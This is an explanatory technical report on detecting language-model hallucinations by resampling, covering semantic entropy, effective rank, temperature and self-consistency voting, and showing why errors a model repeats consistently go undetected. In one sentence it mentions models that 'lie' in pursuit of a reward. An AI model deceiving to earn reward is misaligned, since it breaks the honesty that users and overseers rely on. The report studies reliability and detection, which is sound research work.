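# When a language model repeats the same wrong answer: hallucinations with low uncertainty

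## How repeated sampling is used to spot wrong answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the answer can be fluent, plausible and false. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. They also use the term for statements that a text supplied by the user does not support. Most experiments use a cruder definition and count an answer as a hallucination if it does not match a reference answer.

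Many hallucination detectors sample several answers to the same question and issue a warning if the answers disagree. This method is appealing because it requires neither a database of facts nor the right answer in advance. But a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time, and the detector misses the error because the answers agree. Researchers dispute what causes such errors, whether any other signal exposes them, and whether they will disappear as models improve.

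### Sampling and temperature

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A different random seed (the number that fixes the random draws) can produce a different first word, and the rest of the answer continues from that word. A single prompt therefore has many possible answers, and the probability of each is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

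Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This changes the probabilities but keeps the candidates in the same order. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values at T = 1. T = 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while T = 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0.1 the first token is drawn about 99.9% of the time, and "temperature zero" is shorthand for always taking the most probable token.

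Detectors tend to use two temperatures, a low one for the answer being tested and a high one for the samples they compare it with. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), an early and much-copied method, used temperature 0 for the main answer and temperature 1 for 20 samples. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) used 0.1 for the main answer and 1 for ten samples.

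### Why disagreement came to count as a warning

The original argument is that a model's sampled answers tend to agree when its training text covered the subject well and to vary when it didn't. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has seen many texts about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", nothing in the training text favours one profession, so the probabilities are flat and the model picks a profession more or less by chance. Over 20 samples, the continuations of the first sentence agree, while those of the second vary and are presumably mostly false of whichever John Smith the user had in mind.

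To test this, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand, and judged 73% of them wrong in whole or in part. One version of their detector takes each sentence of the main passage and asks a language model whether each sampled passage supports it. A yes counts as 0, a no counts as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. They also tested the link between probability and truth directly by ranking the sentences by the probabilities GPT-3 had given its own tokens. This ranking scored 83 on a measure of how well false sentences are placed near the top, compared with 73 for a random ranking, which suggests the link is real but fairly loose.

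Logic also supports the method, but only when samples disagree. If a question has one right answer, two incompatible answers cannot both be right, so at least one sample must be wrong. Samples that agree can still all be wrong, so treating agreement as a sign of truth requires assuming that models give varying answers whenever they lack the fact, as in the John Smith case. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) still makes nearly the same assumption when explaining why its experiments include SelfCheckGPT.

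### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word works poorly because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed measuring how much the answers vary in meaning instead. Computing their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps.

First, sample a number of answers to the same prompt. Second, sort them into groups that share a meaning. The test is two-way entailment: two answers belong together if each one, read as a reply to the question, logically implies the other. "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris", and the longer sentence implies it back. In practice a second language model makes the judgement. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none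 matches. Third, add up the probabilities of the answers within each group and compute the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) · ln p(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, the sum is over the groups c, and p(c | x) is the total probability of all answers in group c. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. If the token probabilities are unavailable, as they were for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests, the share of samples in each group can replace p(c | x). They call this the discrete variant and found that it performs about as well.

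An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows why answers are grouped by meaning. Suppose a model answers the question about France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), which gives an entropy of 0.94. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, even though the model now answers Paris nine times in ten. The entropy over meanings drops to 0.33.

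The grouping step also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Some errors put answers with the same meaning into separate groups. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave the correct year in one sample and the correct full date in others. Farquhar and colleagues report that the program counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Other errors merge answers that should stay separate. The Oxford research group OATML describes one in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, its blog post about the Nature paper. The program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same reply to a question about what encephalitis inflames. Merging errors are more worrying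 because they can make a model's answers look consistent when they differ.

### A worked example from SQuAD

Many of these experiments take their questions from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Paid crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote questions about each paragraph and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each question. This produced 107,785 pairs of question and answer. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 examples by hand, they classed 6.1% as ambiguous, meaning that they disagreed with the crowdworker or that the question had no unique answer. An answer that a grader marks wrong on SQuAD is therefore usually, but not always, wrong.

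One SQuAD question is "Who verbally attacked Steve Stone?", and the reference answer is Kent Mercker. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, put it to Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, at temperature 1. The model's main answer was "Steve Stone", which is wrong. They print nine samples, which fall into five meanings:

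| Answer | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| his boss | 4 | 0.444 | 0.360 |
| Steve Stone | 2 | 0.222 | 0.334 |
| Joe Morgan | 1 | 0.111 | 0.244 |
| John Kruk | 1 | 0.111 | 0.244 |
| John Madden | 1 | 0.111 | 0.244 |

The last column adds up to about 1.43 nats. The maximum, for nine samples with nine different meanings, is ln 9, or about 2.20. Since e to the power 1.43 is about 4.2, the spread equals that of a model choosing evenly among roughly four answers. All nine answers are wrong, and even someone who had never heard of Kent Mercker could tell that at least five must be if only one of these meanings is right, because the most frequent answer accounts for only four samples.

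Ten identical answers form a single group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. This score is appropriate when the answer is correct, as in an example from Farquhar and colleagues where every sample names Portugal as the European country whose national music is fado. But the formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so ten copies of a false answer also score 0.

### With the passage or without it

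SQuAD questions come with passages, and what a wrong answer means depends on whether the model sees them. In open-book use, the prompt contains the passage, so an error is a misreading of a text that contains the answer. In closed-book use, the prompt contains only the question, and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. An error on a question as narrow as the one about Steve Stone may then show only that the fact was too obscure for the model to retain, or that the question makes little sense without its passage.

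Farquhar and colleagues ran all their question sets closed-book, including SQuAD. They withheld the passages because recent models made too few errors to study when given them. That is a sensible way to collect guesses, but we can learn little from their SQuAD results about how models misread passages.

### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each answer, and researchers usually summarize how good those scores are with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

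Suppose a model gets three questions wrong, with semantic entropies of 1.43, 0.94 and 0, and two right, with entropies of 0.33 and 0. The AUROC is the share of wrong-right pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy, with a tie counted as half. There are six pairs. The first two wrong answers have higher entropy than both right ones, which gives four pairs. The third has lower entropy than one right answer and ties with the other, which adds a half. The AUROC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. Without the third wrong answer, it would be 1. A detector can therefore perfectly separate right answers from wrong answers that vary across samples, and still get a middling score because the set includes a few wrong answers that stay the same.

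Sampling temperature also affects how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B over four question sets, the average AUROC was 0.67 at temperature 0.1, 0.76 at 0.5, 0.77 at 1.0 and 0.64 at 2.0. At 0.1 the samples are nearly identical, so many wrong answers have entropy as low as that of right answers. The drop at 2.0 is probably due to noise, which scatters the answers even to questions the model would otherwise get right.

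### What the Nature paper claimed, and what it left out

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions: trivia, SQuAD, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary-school maths problems. They used GPT-4 to compare each answer with the reference. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over wordings, without grouping answers by meaning, reached 0.691. A third method, which showed the model its own sampled answers and measured the probability it gave to the main one being true, reached 0.698. A classifier trained to predict from the model's hidden state (the vector of numbers it computes internally) whether the answer was correct reached 0.687.

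These models all date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the margin was large for its time and held across model families and sizes. OATML estimates that the method takes about ten times as much computation as a plain answer, including both the extra samples and the comparisons between them.

An AUROC of 0.790 still leaves about one pair in five in the wrong order. One reason Farquhar and colleagues give is that they target only a subset of hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail like the random seed changes them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the KRAS protein variant G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D. They distinguish confabulations from cases where a model is consistently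 wrong because it learned from erroneous data, where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and where its reasoning or generalisation fails systematically. In their view, these problems have different causes and need different remedies, and grouping them all as hallucination is unhelpful.

The test questions, however, were not sorted that way. The AUROC counts every wrong answer, including consistent errors, so Farquhar and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also conclude that confabulations must be a principal category of error, since the hidden-state classifier can in principle catch other kinds and still performed worse. That conclusion seems too quick. The classifier was a simple logistic regression with 400 training examples per question set, and it could have performed worse because it was weak. We can't infer from the comparison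 what share of the errors were consistent.

"If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's press release for the paper. He added that the most dangerous failures happen when a system is confident and systematic.

"Confabulation" has since been given a second meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an error that persists under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tested, and uses "semantic illusion" for an error that at least one of these changes corrects. Yarin Gal also co-wrote the 2024 Nature paper, which defines confabulation differently. The sotorasib answer, which is right on some draws and wrong on others, is a confabulation by the 2024 definition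 but a semantic illusion by the 2026 one. The Steve Stone answers could be confabulations under both definitions if none of these changes ever produces Kent Mercker, because the 2026 definition allows the wrong answers to vary.

The 2024 sense of "confabulation" is the useful one for a method based on resampling, and this report uses it from here on. A consistent error, by contrast, is a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning in every sample. Mistral-7B made one when Wang and colleagues asked it whom a man named Frick had removed from the police force.

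## The question about Frick and the police force

The SQuAD question "Who did Frick remove from the police force?" has the reference answer "anyone he suspected of being a republican". When Wang and colleagues put it to Mistral-7B at temperature 1, the model answered "the corrupt", and it gave the same answer in all nine further samples they print.

The question gives no first name, place or date. Frick is most likely Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi politician who became interior minister of the German state of Thuringia in 1930. A "republican" would then be a supporter of the Weimar Republic, not of the American party. If so, "the corrupt" misrepresents a political purge as an effort to rid the police of corruption.

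The case is one of twelve that Wang and colleagues print, three from each of four question sets, to show how their detector scores answers. The detector gave "the corrupt" the lowest possible score, even though it measures the spread of the model's hidden states instead of comparing the answers as text, and so might have detected uncertainty that the wording didn't show.

### From ten answers to one number

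The score is called effective rank, and the program computes it in five steps.

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state at the last token, from the exact middle layer of the model. This is a vector of about 4,000 numbers. Wang and colleagues chose the middle layer because earlier research found that it keeps useful information and drops noise, while the final layer is too closely fitted to the training task.
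3. Put the ten vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, and compute its singular values. These are sizes, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions, and they measure how much of the ten vectors lies along each direction. If all ten vectors point the same way, one direction accounts for everything and the other singular values are zero.
4. Divide each singular value σ by the sum of them all, which gives shares p that add up to 1.
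5. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p · ln p, and raise e to that power.

The last step turns the entropy into a count. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an effective rank of 1.89, while shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 2.97, close to 3. Entropy is never negative, so the effective rank can't fall below 1. With ten vectors it can't exceed 10, which it reaches only if they all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers.

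For the Frick question, the first singular value is 1139.24 and the second is about 0.00000000000035, which is rounding error. The first share is therefore 1, the entropy is 0, and the effective rank is e^0 = 1.

This result follows from the repetition alone. When a model processes the same prompt followed by the same tokens, it computes the same hidden state, apart from rounding. Ten identical answers therefore give ten identical columns, and a matrix of identical columns has one non-zero singular value whatever the columns contain. That singular value equals the length of the vector times the square root of ten, so each Frick vector must be about 360 long. Step 4 then divides out the length, and the vector's direction never enters the calculation. If the vector for "the corrupt" differed in some informative way from the vector for a well-known fact, the score would not reflect the difference.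 In this case the detector had access to the model's internal states but used no more information than a comparison of the ten printed answers would.

Wang and colleagues also tried taking vectors from five layers per answer instead of one. That would raise the Frick score above 1, because the layers differ from each other. But it wouldn't help catch the error, since the score for a correct answer repeated ten times would rise similarly.

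### A right answer with the same score

Six of the twelve printed examples show answers by Mistral-7B, three to questions from SQuAD and three to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The table counts the different wordings among each set of ten answers, including the main one.

| Question (shortened) | Main answer | Grade | Wordings | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
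| Whom did Frick remove from the police? | the corrupt | wrong | 1 | 1.00 |
| What share of the world died in the Second World War? | 3% | right | 1 | 1.00 |
| Which 2002 act gave the islanders full British citizenship? | British Overseas Territories Act | right | 2 | 1.70 |
| Who was the temple of Vesta built for? | Vesta | right | 2 | 1.71 |
| Who verbally attacked Steve Stone? | Steve Stone | wrong | 5 | 2.51 |
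| When did the East last win the NBA all-star game? | 2006 | wrong | 4 | 2.73 |

The citizenship question shows how little disagreement it takes to move the score. Nine of the ten answers name the British Overseas Territories Act, and one names the British Nationality Act. The two non-zero singular values are 1153.9 and 328.6, so the shares are 0.778 and 0.222. Their entropy is 0.195 + 0.334 = 0.529, so the score is e^0.529 = 1.70. If we counted answers instead, the shares would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the score would be 1.38. The singular values grow with the square root of the number of answers pointing in a direction, so the one dissenting answer gets a share of 0.222 rather than 0.1.

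The detector therefore ranks the wrong answer about Frick as safer than the right answer about the citizenship act, and as exactly as safe as the right answer about the war. A user has to choose a score above which the detector issues a warning. Since "the corrupt" has the minimum score of 1, any threshold low enough to flag it also flags every other answer the model gives.

Effective rank correctly scores the other two wrong answers in the table above all three right ones. The AUROC over the nine pairs of a wrong and a right answer is 6.5/9, or 0.72. Without the Frick question it would be 1, but we can't estimate the method's general performance from six hand-picked examples.

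### Meanings or wordings?

In all twelve printed examples, the number of non-zero singular values equals the number of different wordings among the ten answers. As in the argument about identical columns, two answers have the same vector exactly when they have the same wording. The hidden states also show how much the vectors differ. The Steve Stone answers have five wordings but an effective rank of only 2.51, presumably because some of the names have nearly parallel vectors.

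The score only partly adjusts for similar meanings. On the question about the temple, seven answers were "Vesta" and three were "the goddess vesta". These mean the same thing, so a score that counted meanings would be 1. If the vectors for the two answers had equal lengths and were at right angles, as unrelated as possible, a seven-to-three split would score 1.96. The actual score is 1.71, slightly higher than the score for the citizenship question, where one of the answers named a different law.

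An error can be consistent in meaning and still receive a score that suggests moderate uncertainty. One example is the response of Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from Meta, to a question about which thyroid hormone analogues researchers have used in human studies. All ten of its answers name the hormones T3 and T4. Most call T3 by its drug name, liothyronine, some leave out the abbreviations, and one uses the chemical name, triiodothyronine. The reference answer is TRIAC, a different compound. If the reference is right, this is a consistent error like "the corrupt", but its effective rank is 2.02 because there are three wordings. The same model's correct answer about genes that affect the response to warfarin, a blood thinner, scores 2.03. A program that correctly grouped the thyroid answers by meaning would give them a semantic entropy of 0.

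Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers come with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence. For example, Llama-2-7b-chat correctly named French as the language that became official in Canada in September 1969, but its samples also included "Quebec" and "constitution", giving an effective rank of 2.82. They don't report how many of the wrong answers in their experiments had an effective rank of 1, and we can't infer that number from twelve illustrations.

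### Did the model see the passage?

Whether "the corrupt" is a misreading or a guess depends on whether the prompt contained the SQuAD passage. Wang and colleagues' description of their experimental set-up doesn't make this clear, but two of their remarks suggest that it did. They include SQuAD to test "context understanding and text inference", and when they discuss their weaker results on it, they describe the task as comprehension rather than recall.

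The Steve Stone answers suggest the opposite. Stone was a baseball pitcher who became a broadcaster. Joe Morgan and John Kruk also became commentators after playing baseball, and John Madden became one after coaching American football. These seem to be names that a model associates with sports broadcasting. A passage that reports an attack on Stone by Kent Mercker might mention another baseball figure, but it would be unlikely to mention Madden, and a model given the passage would have little reason to name him.

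Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages from all five of their question sets. Wang and colleagues compare effective rank with semantic entropy on four of those sets, and would have withheld the passages too if they kept the same arrangement. The citizenship question doesn't help to decide whether they did, since a model could have copied the name of the act from a passage or remembered it.

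The Frick answers all agree, which is slight evidence for the other side, since a model guessing about an unidentified man might be expected to vary its guesses, as Mistral-7B did about Steve Stone. But the wording of the question considerably narrows the likely guesses, because corrupt officers are the people one would expect anyone to remove from a police force.

That is the closed-book reading, which seems much more likely. The model had no way to tell whether the question was about Wilhelm Frick, Henry Clay Frick (the American industrialist) or someone else, so it gave the most conventional answer. Wang and colleagues attribute errors of this type to false facts stored in the model, but the model could have guessed from the wording without having stored anything about Frick.

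If the question was open-book, the passage in the prompt contained the answer word for word, as SQuAD passages do, and the model still got it wrong all ten times. That would be a more serious failure, because many systems put retrieved documents in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory, and their users would take ten matching answers based on a document as strong evidence. Without a record of the prompt, the Frick case can't prove that this happens.

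### Grading by shared words

A program also decided that "the corrupt" was wrong. Wang and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap between two texts, and counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.5 against the reference. In its usual form the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where m and n are the numbers of words in the two texts and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. "The corrupt" has no word in common with "anyone he suspected of being a republican", so L is 0 and so is the score.

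The grade is right here. The two phrases pick out people by different criteria, and a human marker with the passage at hand would also fail "the corrupt". The answer is wrong even though the question, when used closed-book, arguably has no unique answer for a reader who doesn't know which Frick it means. That ambiguity suggests that the share of ambiguous SQuAD questions is higher without the passages than the 6.1% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found with them.

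But the same rule would also have failed a good answer. If Mistral-7B had replied "republicans", then even with singular and plural treated as the same word, L would be 1 and the score would be 2 divided by 8, or 0.25. "Suspected republicans" would score 4 divided by 9, or 0.44, and also fail. Yet the British Nationality Act, the wrong law in the citizenship example, passes with 4 divided by 8, or exactly 0.5, because it shares "British" and "Act" with the five-word reference "British Overseas Territories Act 2002".

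Wang and colleagues defend ROUGE-L by likening it to marking a short-answer exam by keywords. They argue that scores based on comparing vectors change too much when a modifier is added, and that testing whether two answers imply each other would require another model. Their defence, which they base on their review of cases, has some force for very short references. "Yuri gagarin" scores 0.67 against "gagarin", and "3%" scores the same against "about 3%". The defence is weaker where the reference is a seven-word clause, or where another word would also be correct. The reference for the location of the sphenoid bone is "skull", so the rule marks "head" wrong, an answer that two of Llama-2-7b-chat's samples gave. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend more robust grading for long answers and conversations.

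Grading mistakes matter more for consistent errors than for wrong answers in general. If Mistral-7B had learned about the purge and answered "republicans" ten times, the printed record would have shown a grade of 0 and an effective rank of 1, just as it does for "the corrupt". Models tend to repeat correct answers they have learned well, so when the grader wrongly fails a correct answer, it often looks like a consistent error.

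Suppose a model gives the same correct answer every time to each of 500 questions, and the grader wrongly marks 4% of them, or 20, as errors. If the model also makes 30 real consistent errors, then 20 of the 50 apparent ones, or 40%, are grading mistakes. Counting consistent errors accurately therefore requires checking the flagged answers by hand, or at least with a better grader.

The common alternative is to use a language model as the grader. Farquhar and colleagues did so and checked its verdicts against human ones. Ielanskyi (2026) reports in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that combining several such judges reduces bias when researchers compare detectors on question answering. A panel of judges would presumably accept "republicans". It would help less where the reference answer is itself wrong or incomplete, as the one about thyroid hormones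 may be.

### Why the scores are lower on SQuAD

The AUROCs for Mistral-7B show how the detector performs beyond the printed examples:

| Question set | Effective rank | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (life sciences) | 0.856 | 0.851 |
| Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.763 | 0.755 |
| SQuAD | 0.721 | 0.724 |

On SQuAD both methods put about 28% of the pairs of wrong and right answers in the wrong order, roughly twice the share on BioASQ. Results for the two Llama models were also worse on SQuAD than on BioASQ. Wang and colleagues, who tested them, suggest that the link between hidden states and uncertainty is less regular when a task calls for complex reading. This would make sense if the model had the passages, but it doesn't explain why the performance of semantic entropy, which doesn't use the middle layer, drops just as far on Mistral-7B.

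If the model didn't have the passages, there are simpler explanations. Crowdworkers wrote each SQuAD question to go with a paragraph, so the model can guess an answer to many of them from the wording, and its guess can be the same every time. The reference answers are copied word for word from the paragraph, so ROUGE-L is more likely to mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. Both effects lower the AUROC, so it can't be used to work out how much each contributes.

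The two detectors are practically tied. Effective rank came first in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but its average lead over semantic entropy is about 0.004. The results change by much more than that when the number of samples changes. On SQuAD with Mistral-7B, effective rank scored 0.721 with ten samples, 0.695 with fifteen and 0.743 with twenty, and semantic entropy's score also fell and then rose. Effective rank is a little faster, at 9.5 seconds per question compared with 11.7, because it doesn't need a second model to group the answers. But it needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

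Wang and colleagues also tried working without resampling. Using Llama-2-7b-chat, they measured the effective rank of a single answer's hidden states across every three consecutive layers. The average was about 1.9 for both right and wrong answers, and the AUROC was about 0.57, barely better than guessing. In these experiments, the spread of the hidden states was useful only when it reflected differences between answers, and there were none among the ten answers about Frick.

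## Why more samples do not reveal a repeated error

Asking Mistral-7B about Frick fifty or a hundred times, instead of ten, would show more precisely how often it answers "the corrupt", but not that this answer is wrong.

1. For a given prompt and temperature, the model's weights fix a probability for every possible answer, and so for every possible meaning.
2. Each sample is one draw from those probabilities. The share of samples with a given meaning is an estimate of its probability, and four times as many samples halve the typical error of the estimate.
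3. Semantic entropy and similar scores summarise how the samples divide among meanings. As samples accumulate, the score settles on the value that the underlying probabilities imply.
4. Those probabilities depend on the prompt, the weights and the temperature. The facts about Frick can affect them only through the training text or a passage in the prompt, and drawing another sample changes neither.

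Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.95 and a particular wrong answer to another with probability 0.95. In both cases, the remaining 0.05 goes to a single alternative. The entropy is about 0.20 nats for both questions, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that entropy more precise.

Agreement between samples still carries some information, because models tend to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. More samples help a detector use this tendency. But some wrong answers are as probable as typical right ones, and this overlap limits the AUROC however many samples the detector draws.

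### How often a wrong answer fills every sample

If a wrong answer has probability p and the draws are independent, all n samples return it with probability p to the power n.

| Probability of the wrong answer | All 10 agree | All 20 agree | All 100 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Ten samples can make a model look certain when it isn't quite. If a wrong answer has probability 0.9, a hundred samples would almost always include other answers, about ten on average, and the entropy would be near 0.33. But a right answer with probability 0.9 has the same entropy. Even in a hundred samples, a wrong answer with probability 0.999 would usually be the only one given.

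By the same formula, an answer with probability 0.74 appears in all ten samples about 5% of the time, so the ten matching answers in the Frick record are weak evidence that the model gave "the corrupt" a probability much above 0.74. For a hundred matching answers, that figure would be 0.97. Mistral-7B may well have given some probability to an answer about republicans, and a longer run might have produced it. But it would have been one answer among many copies of "the corrupt", and nothing would have marked it as correct.

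These numbers are based on the assumption that each draw is independent once the prompt is fixed. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) tests this assumption by separating the agreement among wrong answers that would be expected from independent draws, given the model's preferences on each question, from any agreement beyond that. Extra agreement would make unanimous errors more common than the table shows.

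### Voting for the same mistake

A related technique, called self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Adding samples makes it more likely to return whichever answer the model already gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose there are two candidates and the wrong one has probability 0.6. A single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 63 is right only 5% of the time. If the right answer had probability 0.6 instead, a vote of 63 samples would raise accuracy from 60% to 95%.

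*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measures how often voting lowers accuracy by comparing the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of one sample. It reports that voting lowers accuracy on most hard science problems for small models, and confirms this rate on 151 held-out problems. Two checks that used only a few samples to choose which problems to vote on failed to prevent the loss.

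Longer reasoning doesn't make wrong answers more varied either. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights, collected 74,944 samples over five benchmarks, and measured the chance that two independently drawn wrong answers match. For example, among the nine printed samples about Steve Stone, all wrong, 7 of the 36 possible pairs match, or 19%, while every pair of the Frick samples matches. With reasoning on, the chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, all ten would rise about once in 1,024 attempts.

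The loss in accuracy was smaller than that result might suggest. Althoubi found that reasoning also reduced, by a factor of 2.7, the number of problems on which varied answers could change the outcome of a vote.

### What temperature changes

Changing the temperature can make a model look nearly certain or quite unsure without changing its weights. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software squares both numbers, which gives 0.81 and 0.01, and rescales them to about 0.99 and 0.01. Fifteen samples then all agree 83% of the time, compared with 21% at temperature 1.

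Raising the temperature makes the samples vary more. An answer with probability 0.98 at temperature 1 has a probability of about 0.875 at temperature 2, and the chance that ten samples all return it falls from 82% to 26%. The samples would then disagree on many errors that were previously consistent, but they would disagree just as often on correct answers that had the same probability, because the calculation does not depend on whether an answer is correct.

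Wang and colleagues tested the effect on Mistral-7B at four temperatures. Their AUROCs on SQuAD were:

| Temperature | Effective rank | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.645 | 0.633 |
| 0.5 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| 1.0 | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| 2.0 | 0.575 | 0.559 |

The low scores at temperature 0.1 fit the earlier explanation that samples hardly vary at that setting. A third detector, based on asking the model whether its answer is false, had almost the same AUROC on SQuAD at 0.1 as at 0.5 (0.641 and 0.655), while the AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 0.10. At 2.0, semantic entropy was not much better than guessing. Its score at that temperature was lowest on SQuAD out of the four question sets, although it fell slightly more on Natural Questions between 1.0 and 2.0.

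The best settings are in the middle of the range, where right answers mostly stay the same across samples and many wrong answers vary. A consistent error also stays the same across samples at these settings.

### What more samples bought in practice

Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments with fifteen and twenty samples per question. Semantic entropy's AUROCs on SQuAD were:

| Samples | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-13b-chat | Mistral-7B |
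|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.724 |
| 15 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| 20 | 0.758 | 0.736 | 0.753 |

The smaller Llama model gained 0.04 from the extra samples and the larger one gained nothing. Mistral-7B got worse and then better, which suggests that differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are partly noise. On average across all four question sets, going from ten to twenty samples raised semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.005 to 0.02 and doubled the compute needed to generate answers.

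This is roughly what you would expect if ten samples already give a usable estimate of the spread and the remaining errors come from something else. The averages at twenty samples were between 0.75 and 0.79, so the detector still put more than a fifth of the pairs of wrong and right answers in the wrong order. Consistent errors must cause some of these misorderings, along with grading mistakes and right answers that happen to vary.

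### Why the hidden states match when the answers do

The ten Frick answers gave ten matching vectors because chance enters the process at only one point, the draw of the next token. Everything else is arithmetic with fixed weights. Wang and colleagues write the step as

h(t) = f( h(t−1), y(t); θ )

where h(t) is the hidden state after token t, y(t) is the token just drawn, θ stands for the weights, and f is a deterministic function, one that always gives the same output for the same input.

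All ten samples about Frick start from the same prompt, so the model computes the same hidden states and the same probabilities for the first word each time. The software then draws a random number for each sample, perhaps 0.31 for one and 0.74 for another. If both numbers fall in the range assigned to "the", both samples continue with "the". The model receives only the token, not the random number, so its next computation is also the same for both. If the two samples receive the same token at every step, only rounding can make their vectors differ.

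In Wang and colleagues' formula, perturbations to the model's internal states can come only from the choice of token. Their introduction instead describes inherent randomness in the forward pass, where small perturbations push the internal states of an ill-informed model apart until a hallucination appears. If a model comes close to choosing another word at some step, this would be visible in its token probabilities at that step but not in a comparison of ten identical finished answers.

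A trained classifier might still find something informative in the vector for "the corrupt", but nine more copies of that vector would add nothing.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a model's predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that more training wouldn't remove. If someone asks for the name of a planet, several answers are equally good, so even a well-informed model's answers will vary. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and better training data would reduce it. Wang and colleagues consider epistemic uncertainty particularly important for detecting hallucinations.

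They express the distinction by splitting the variance of a hidden state h into two parts:

Var(h) = E[ Var(h | θ) ] + Var( E[h | θ] )

The outer average in the first term and the outer variance in the second run over many possible sets of weights θ. The first term, the aleatoric part, measures how much h varies across repeated samples with the weights fixed. The second, the epistemic part, measures how much the average h changes from one plausible set of weights to another. The reasoning is that differently trained models should agree on a question if the data are sufficient to answer it.

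The same split works for answers. Suppose two copies of a model learned from the same text in a different order. One copy answers "the corrupt" with probability 0.98 and "republicans" with probability 0.02, and the other does the reverse. If we count "the corrupt" as 1 and "republicans" as 0, the variance within each copy is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. The two copies average 0.98 and 0.02, so the variance between them is 0.48 squared, or about 0.23. The total is 0.25. Someone with access to only one copy sees only the variance within it, about 8% of the total, however often they repeat the question.

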